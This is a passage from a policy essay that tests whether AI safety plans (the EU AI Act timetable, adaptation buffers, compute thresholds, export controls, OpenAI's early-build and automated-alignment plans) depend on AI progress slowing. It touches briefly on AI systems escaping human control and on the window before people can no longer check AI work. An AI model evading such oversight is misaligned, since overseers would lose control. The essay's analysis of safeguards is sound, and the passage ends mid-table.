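A safeguard with a lead time of *L* months is late if *L* is greater than *T*. For the plan to work, progress must then slow by a factor of *L*/*T*, assuming the slowdown starts at once. The table below gives this factor for a 50% horizon of one working week in November 2026 and a doubling every 3.6 months, the latest measured rate.

| Lead time of the safeguard | Needed before month-long tasks | Needed before three-month tasks | Needed before year-long tasks |
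|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Progress 1.6 times slower | On time | On time |
| 2 years | 3.2 times slower | 1.8 times slower | 1.2 times slower |
| 4 years | 6.3 times slower | 3.6 times slower | 2.3 times slower |

The slowdown in computing power that looks likely around 2029 would come too late to help any of these safeguards.

Errors in measuring the horizon change arrival dates less than one might expect. METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. At the current rate of growth, a 20% reduction moves an arrival date by about five weeks, and the factor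 of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found moves it by only about four months.

Choosing the wrong ability in the second step causes a far larger error. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and each tenfold gap equals a year of growth at the current rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, they would lag the extrapolated ones by about a year and a half. Naam finds that OpenAI's has been growing much more slowly, which would make the lag longer. A planner worried about AI that finds flaws in software, where a computer can check the result, should therefore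 use something close to METR's trend. For AI that runs a research program by itself, the safeguard probably has more time.

### Robust, delayed or failed

The fifth step gives each case one of three outcomes. A plan is *robust* in a given case if it still reaches its goal. It is *delayed* if the safeguard arrives after the ability and some harm occurs in between, but the safeguard works from then on. It has *failed* if a late safeguard cannot reach the goal at all, because the harm is irreversible or the new ability defeats the safeguard. A plan that fails when no slowdown comes is slowdown-dependent, whether or not that was intended.

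A slowdown that begins after the ability has arrived adds nothing to the time available.

The third case, which is easier to overlook, is a slowdown that also delays the safeguard. Suppose a chip shortage makes AI progress *k* times slower, but the safeguard is a research project that needs the same chips and slows by the same factor. The ability arrives after *kT* months and the safeguard after *kL*, so a safeguard that was going to be late will be late by *k* times as many months. A chip shortage wouldn't delay a law, because passing one doesn't require chips. A funding shortage could slow safety work more than AI progress if companies first cut the teams that earn no revenue.

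A safeguard delayed during a slowdown may come too late if progress jumps when the slowdown ends. If an agreed pause halves the pace of progress for two years, a planner might reasonably extrapolate from the slower pace and move the safeguard's deadline back. But once the pause ends, the overhang could let developers reach the ability not much later than they would have on the old trend. To be robust in this case, the safeguard has to be ready when the pause ends.

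### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Some of the heaviest apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Companies originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply, but in July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates.

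The official aims were to simplify the law, reduce the burden on companies and address "acknowledged implementation challenges", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One such challenge was the lack of technical standards, which give companies a detailed way to show that they meet a legal duty. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and support tools, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final text sets fixed dates instead, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the duties can still start before the standards are ready.

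So the lead time for the high-risk duties included the time needed both to pass the law and to write the standards, and the law was ready first. The lead time for stand-alone systems, counted from the Act's entry into force, has grown from 24 months to 40.

Time horizons grow about fivefold during a sixteen-month delay if they double every seven months. They grow sixteenfold if they double every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier chart, and about 22-fold at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. On that last trend, the longest horizon was about half a working week when the duties were first due, and it will be about eleven working weeks when they begin in December 2027 and about a working year by August 2028.

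These multiples are a poor measure of the harm from the delay, because most high-risk systems don't need long horizons. Software that ranks job applicants or predicts who will repay a loan has existed for years, and much of it uses old statistical methods. It was in use before the safeguard, and no slowdown in AI could have changed that. On the test, the high-risk duties count as delayed, because applicants and borrowers go without their protection for another sixteen months and then get it.

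Longer horizons do change what the duties will apply to. An employer who uses AI to score applications in 2026 might by 2028 have an agent that writes the advertisement, interviews the candidates and recommends one. Standards that experts wrote for the first system may fit the second badly.

Defenders of the Act can reply that a law binds later models too. Its labeling duty, for example, requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while newer ones had to comply from August. The high-risk categories also describe uses of AI, so they go out of date more slowly than a threshold of training compute, which may miss capable models as methods improve.

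That reply is good when the harm recurs and the law can stop the next instance, but poor when the first instance is the problem. If someone were counting on the high-risk duties to prevent an AI-assisted attack that disables a power grid, and the ability to carry out such an attack arrived in early 2027, the plan would have failed, no matter how many later models the law covered.

The amendment also shows that the EU can correct a law in about eight months, from proposal to entry into force. At the latest rate, horizons would grow almost fivefold in that time. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the timing very last-minute, since the amendment was published nine days before the old deadline. New prohibitions in the same amendment applied from 2 December 2026, four months after it entered into force. A ban generally needs less preparation than a duty to test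 and document a system, so lawmakers who are short of time can choose a simpler safeguard that takes effect sooner.

### Plans that rely on slow adoption

Some planners expect AI to keep improving quickly but count on society to adopt it slowly. The best-known version of this view is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from *diffusion*, the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, however fast methods improve.

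Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, retrained their workers and managed them differently. The gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution is sensible. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already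 prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars needed over two decades of gradually expanding trials.

If diffusion takes decades, society has time to build what Narayanan and Kapoor call *resilience*, the ability to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. This plan does unusually well on the first case of the test, in which the slowdown never comes. It doesn't need AI progress to slow, so the lack of a slowdown doesn't directly undermine it.

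The plan depends on slow adoption instead, and the evidence on adoption is mixed. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also rose sharply in the first half of 2026. But people can use a product without relying on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that the 40% amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did.

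The best evidence on the effects of heavy AI use comes from software, where adoption has gone furthest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more *commits* (saved batches of changes). These developers worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases.

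Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is ready and launch it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. In the simplest version of the economists' formula, with equal weights on both, unlimited AI output would raise the final product by only about 26%. The study's own model has several layers of production, but human effort limits the gains in the same way.

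Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces. The number of new applications rose in three of them, sharply in two, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any so far. The new applications may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Employment records support the same conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, report that New York began asking companies in March 2025 whether AI was a reason for mass layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and the state confirmed only one that had answered yes, though companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause. A study by Federal Reserve economists found that software employment was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more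 slowly than it would have without AI. The critic oliviahelens, who disputes the essay in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that its predictions about the labor market in 2035 are probably closer to right than wrong.

This is good support for expecting slow economic effects but much weaker support for a safety plan, which needs to cover three kinds of danger separately.

Dangers that come from organizations using AI badly, such as a hospital trusting a faulty diagnosis, do depend on adoption. Slow adoption gives regulators time to see problems in a few places before they appear everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies can choose to keep adoption slow by holding people legally accountable for what their AI systems do. The pace of adoption therefore depends partly on policy, which takes time to put in place and can be delayed. Their 2025 essay cited the EU AI Act as one of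 the limits on high-risk uses, and a year later the EU postponed the relevant part.

Misuse is different because an attacker can skip the slow process of organizational adoption, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their case on misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They note that tools for finding software flaws automatically have far outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders made better use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. However, the organizations that Kapoor and Narayanan consider poorly defended, including schools, hospitals and small government agencies, are the sort that adopt technology slowly, which adds to the danger they face.

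Some dangers could also arise inside an AI company before anyone outside uses its systems. If AI systems speed up AI research, as METR concluded they were doing at Anthropic, those dangers don't depend on how many hospitals have adopted them. Demirer and colleagues' data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, so their study can't show whether the human bottlenecks they found also apply to that software.

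The plan therefore passes the test in some parts but not in others. Early-warning systems and technical expertise in government help at any speed of adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them partly for that reason. They want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, which is close to what *robust* means here. They also favor some measures, such as wide release of open models, that they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Those measures would have failed if such an AI arrived on a fast trend, and Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Whether a government could do so in time again depends on lead time, and a model that anyone can download is hard to recall.

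### Adaptation buffers

Planners can also try to lengthen the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when everyone can use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged governments to also reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available for this an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when experts can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

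Toner points out that the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive to train, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to stop an ability from ever spreading would need increasingly intrusive controls as the necessary equipment got cheaper. Toner would rather use the time before an ability spreads to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power grid operators improve their security.

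There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay its end by holding back open versions of their most capable models for a while, or researchers can make it start earlier by getting better at predicting dangerous abilities. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

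The length of a buffer depends on how fast the best models improve, even though a buffer doesn't require them to improve more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers can foresee an ability four doublings of the time horizon in advance, and that open models match the leading ones after six months. If horizons double every seven months, the buffer lasts 34 months. If they double every 3.6 months, it lasts about 20, even though open models are still six months behind. A government could probably stockpile masks in 20 months. A universal flu vaccine, which Toner also suggests, would very likely take longer, and would count as delayed.

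Open models may also lag by less than Toner hoped. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They conclude that restrictions achieve little and that resilience should come first. But they also explain that governments have done little about resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and many private organizations to act together, which the US federal government is bad at. In the test, each day that nobody starts building a safeguard adds a day to its lead time.

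If no slowdown comes, and AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances". Toner is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. A plan that relies on buffers can therefore work against a single, foreseeable kind of misuse, but it can come too late against several at once and offer no protection against loss of control.

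### Two ways to misuse the test

The arrival dates in the third step are forecasts and should not be treated as a schedule. A safeguard with a two-year lead time would be ready about three and a half months after AI can do year-long tasks if horizons double every 3.6 months, but about sixteen months before if they double every seven. Someone who used only the faster rate might abandon a good safeguard, and someone who used only the slower one might see no reason to hurry. If the verdict changes between two plausible rates, the entry should give both verdicts and the rate at which the verdict changes, which in this example is a doubling every 4.2 months.

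Official dates need the same test. A company that was certain the high-risk duties would start in August 2026 would have been wrong by sixteen months, and so would a planner who counted on the protection starting then.

The opposite mistake is to call a plan fragile because it would work better with more time, which is true of almost every safeguard. A mask stockpile that is half full when a pandemic begins still protects the people who get the masks, and a power company that has fixed its worst security flaws is safer than one that has fixed none. Such plans are less effective when progress is fast, but they don't depend on a slowdown unless the unfinished part is essential to the goal. A treaty that works only once every major power has signed it is different, because it may protect nobody if only half of them have signed. A reader can tell the two kinds of plan apart by asking what each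 would have achieved if work on it stopped on the day the dangerous ability arrived.

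## Plans that control AI through scarce computing power

Toner's adaptation buffers are based on the assumption that dangerous abilities will spread. *Compute governance* is the attempt to influence who gets those abilities, and when, by controlling the chips that developers need. Its tools include reporting rules, legal thresholds for training compute, and export controls.

### Why computing power looked governable

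*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed case for controlling AI through computing power. Chips are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share. AI computing is *detectable*, because large training runs take thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity. It is *excludable*, because a seller can refuse to supply a particular buyer. It is *quantifiable*, because developers can report how much they use and regulators can check the figure. A few companies also dominate the supply chain, including chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the circuits.

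Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry of AI chips, a requirement to report large training runs, and a system in which several parties must approve a risky run before it starts. They disagreed about which of these would be desirable. Their list also includes changing the overall pace of AI progress, but most of the other measures don't require a slowdown.

Plans that control AI through scarce computing power work only as long as a dangerous ability requires more chips than a developer outside the controls can get. AI can progress quickly while that remains true, and the controls can fail even if progress is slow.

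Suppose an ability at first takes *M* times as much training compute as such a developer can get. If the compute it needs shrinks by a factor *g* each year, and the developer's own compute grows by a factor *h*, the controls last

$$\frac{\ln M}{\ln g + \ln h}\ \text{years}$$

A hundredfold margin would last 3.2 years if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.4-fold a year. A thousandfold margin would last 4.8 years. If AI systems sped up research so much that efficiency grew tenfold a year, the hundredfold margin would last less than two years.

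Sastry and colleagues listed progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of their approach, along with narrow models that are dangerous without much compute and other countries' incentive to build their own supply chains. They advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone and to review periodically which technology they control.

### Thresholds written in FLOP

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. A White House order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California used the same threshold in its law on frontier models.

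Better methods erode both thresholds. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes much less three years later:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^3} \approx 4 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

It would drop below the EU threshold after about two years. At the slightly slower rate CNAS estimated, it would still take only about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after three years.

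Data that Epoch AI (2026) published with a comparison of open and closed models shows how far this has gone.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? | Above 10<sup>26</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133 | No | No |
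| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 142 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher with less than a sixth of the compute. That implies efficiency growth of at least 2.9-fold a year, close to the tripling assumed above. Kimi K2.5 used little more than half the EU's threshold and scored about as well as Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute. Even GPT-5, which had the top score on the index when it came out, appears to fall below the American threshold, although Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, so the index probably overstates how capable DeepSeek and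 Kimi are, but that seems unlikely to account for all of Kimi's 22-point lead over GPT-4.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) warned that such thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. No government had justified choosing 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations over some other number. Small models were already beating much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. And some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of memorized data, already occurred in models far below either threshold.

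Hooker also objected that training compute leaves out inference compute. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 less than two months later. The updated DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, scored nine points higher than V3 with only about a fifth more training compute, so a threshold based on training compute can miss much of the improvement.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, so regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine. The European Commission can also adjust the EU's threshold and designate models that fall below it.

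This is a good reply as long as the developers with the most compute reach each new ability first. Kimi K2.5 was below the EU threshold, but GPT-5, which was above it, had scored slightly higher five months earlier. A regulator who tested GPT-5 would have had about five months' notice of what a model outside the rules would be able to do. The reply doesn't help someone who wants to keep an ability out of unexamined models altogether.

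Updating the threshold is also hard, because whether it should rise or fall depends on its purpose. To keep covering only the largest training runs, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to rise about fourfold a year, reaching 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> after three years. To keep covering models of the same ability, it would have to fall to 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> over the same period, about 1,700 times lower than the threshold for the largest runs. Hooker suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. The percentile would follow the largest models, and the index could pick out smaller ones that are unusually capable.

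### What export controls have gained so far

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has since expanded the controls in stages, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Safety planners would gain time, because if Chinese developers fall behind, fewer companies can build the most dangerous systems and governments have longer to prepare.

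Most of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, so measurements of how far open models lag also roughly indicate how far China lags. Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and finds when the best closed models were last at that level. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

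| Source | Date | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five technical fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | General | 6 |

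The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked two months behind. CAISI found that it scored 97% on a mathematics contest, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but 44% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Epoch AI's figure also rises from four months to six if an open model has to score higher than the closed model, rather than come within the margin of error.

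The best estimate of the US lead over China is probably eight months, because it comes from private tests, which developers can't prepare for. The lead may be longer if US developers are holding back stronger models. Time horizons now grow almost fivefold in eight months, so the difference in ability is large. But eight months is short compared with the time most safeguards take to build. If a government needed two years to build one and started when the leading US model reached a dangerous ability, it would finish sixteen months after Chinese models reached the same ability.

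CNAS had projected a much longer lag, of two to three years by 2027, for a developer limited to older chips. Chinese companies could still rent newer chips in other countries, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the projection. The controls also can't account for the whole lag, because Amazon, an American company with no such restrictions, has a best open model about three months behind Moonshot's.

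### Distillation and rented chips

A developer with few chips can benefit from computing power that a rival has already used, through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

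People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed little to Kimi K3, which Moonshot built with far fewer resources than its American rivals have.

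Distillation seems to matter to at least one developer, Zhipu AI. The company missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a developer catch up much more than it helps one take the lead.

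The US government now also restricts rented chips. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued it, says it is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing controls through remote access. Exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, or a twentieth of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Data centers that already supply more than this have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

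Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. One source said the rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so on average it equals the lag at launch plus half the interval. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was about three months behind when it came out. If every new model launched that far behind, the average lag would be six months with a release every six months, and nine months with a release every year. Smaller updates in between, such as K3.1 Pro, would reduce both figures.

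Readers will be able to check the Moonshot forecast against the release date of the company's next major model. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the next one would be due around January 2027 at the same pace, or in July 2027 or later if the forecast is right. The forecast applies only if Moonshot loses its overseas chips.

### Delay against substitution

Some evidence supports the view that export controls work, but slowly. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A control on new chips can take years to have its full effect because companies keep the chips they already own or rent. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as suddenly in trouble because Washington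 and their American rivals were tightening access at the same time. By Epoch AI's measure, the average lag of open models had already grown from three months to four.

So far the evidence of delay is weak. One extra month is a small change, and Epoch AI's two figures cover periods of very different lengths. The reports about Moonshot and Zhipu AI came from unnamed people a week after the new rule took effect, and much of what they described had not happened yet.

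One argument against these plans is that scarce compute makes developers find substitutes sooner. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4 in November, while GLM-5.5 was still delayed. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. When developers publish such methods or release the models, everyone needs less compute for the same ability, which weakens both export controls and legal compute thresholds.

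It is hard to know how many of these methods would have appeared anyway, because American developers also work on efficiency to do more with the chips they have. A fair test would compare how fast algorithmic efficiency improves at restricted and unrestricted companies with similar staff. Both arguments could also be right over different periods. A sudden loss of chips can delay a model already in training, while a new method may take years to develop. Controls therefore look more useful for gaining a few months than for gaining a decade.

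### If compute stops being the scarce input

If methods improved so much that a dangerous ability needed few chips, reporting thresholds would still let governments see what the largest developers were building. Governments would get some warning if one of those developers reached the ability first, but none if a small company got there first with a new method. A system for approving risky training runs would fail more completely, because the run that produced the dangerous ability would be too small to need approval.

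Export controls could no longer keep the ability from a rival country, but they would still limit how many copies of a model its companies could run. That limit matters for dangers that depend on scale, such as a very large workforce of AI researchers, but much less for dangers that require only a few copies. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

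Licenses for remote access would still help governments learn who rents large amounts of computing power, but they would reveal little about people who use their own machines. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

Safeguards against distillation don't depend on chips being scarce. They could become more important if chips were plentiful, because the strongest models' answers would then be one of the few things a lagging developer couldn't buy. But they stop being useful once a developer releases an equally strong model for anyone to download.

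Governments could also try to control the trained models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025, included export controls on the parameters of some models. In May 2025, officials announced that they would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule that tightened access to chips formally removed the controls on parameters.

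## Company plans that need gradual progress or a pause near danger

Compute governance works only while chips are scarce. But in 2023 OpenAI argued that this scarcity made it safer to build powerful AI early, before chips became plentiful. AI companies have since made other plans that depend on timing. They hope AI systems will help solve the safety problem before those systems become too capable to check, and they have promised in various ways to hold back if their systems approach a dangerous threshold.

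### The case for building early

In OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, chief executive Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to adapt. More controversially, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", where takeoff is the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He reasoned that if AGI came soon, companies would find it easier to coordinate, and there would be less unused computing power available to speed up the takeoff.

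*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the full argument, which has four premises. Its two writers did not work at OpenAI and were not fully convinced by the argument.

1. A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one, because safety work and laws can keep up.
2. An early takeoff is more likely to be gradual, because chips are scarce and the few leading companies are Western and fairly cautious.
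3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly and governments tend to respond to what they can see.
4. People can get through a gradual takeoff safely.

Under the third premise, a pause trades later time for time now. One commenter guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later, when progress is faster. Another thought that a month during takeoff was worth ten earlier months for *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If both guesses are right, a pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of thirty. Under the first guess, a pause gives a net gain only if a later month is worth less than two earlier ones.

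The second premise has held up worst, because developers' own spending undermined it. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year, so a fixed budget would have bought about twice as much computing power at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. Over those two years, the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew about 9.5-fold, and its computing power grew even more because newer chips do more work per watt. The success of early models created the demand that paid for the chips, so building early probably made chips plentiful sooner than waiting would have. By February 2024, critics on the same forum were arguing that Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy.

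Defenders can reply that chips already in use are not an overhang. Developers trained models on new chips as they arrived, the public saw each generation, and no model jumped years ahead of the trend. If OpenAI had held back, a competitor might have bought the same chips. That is a fair account of the years so far, but chips in use can be reassigned. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, so in principle a run could have grown fortyfold without any new chips. That equals 2.7 years of compute growth at a fourfold annual rate. No company owns all those chips, but OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025, and switching that half to research would have roughly doubled its research compute at once.

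The argument also assumes that hardware sets the pace of takeoff. A software feedback loop could make the final part of takeoff fast even with a fixed number of chips, and METR's finding that AI had helped to double the pace at Anthropic suggests that such a loop may have begun. If compute and research labor are complements, a good reply is that scarce chips would still limit how many automated researchers a company could run. But the leading companies have more chips now than they had in 2023. As another commenter on the reconstruction objected, takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can't make takeoff slow by choosing to start early.

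Altman expected the final stages to go quickly, and wrote that it would probably be important for developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures. The plan therefore depends on a slowdown at the end. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared it to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

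Coordination has become harder because the best Chinese models are now only about eight months behind the American ones, but easier because some of the people who would have to agree now say they want to slow down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to pace AI development. In September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

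### Research plans with a deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use many copies of it to do the rest of the work. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after creating it.

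The idea of handing alignment research to AI continued after the team ended. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman had already proposed in his 2023 post using AI to check the outputs of more complex models and, later, to think of new alignment techniques. Supporters argue that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that fairly narrow AI systems can help. Each generation of models could then help align the next, as long as progress has no sudden jumps.

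The plan has to be carried out after AI systems can do useful research but before people can no longer check the systems' work. The length of this window is the number of times the time horizon doubles between those two points, multiplied by the doubling time. Nobody knows where either point lies, so the table shows the window's length for some plausible guesses.

| AI can help at | People can't check beyond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
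|---|---|---|---|
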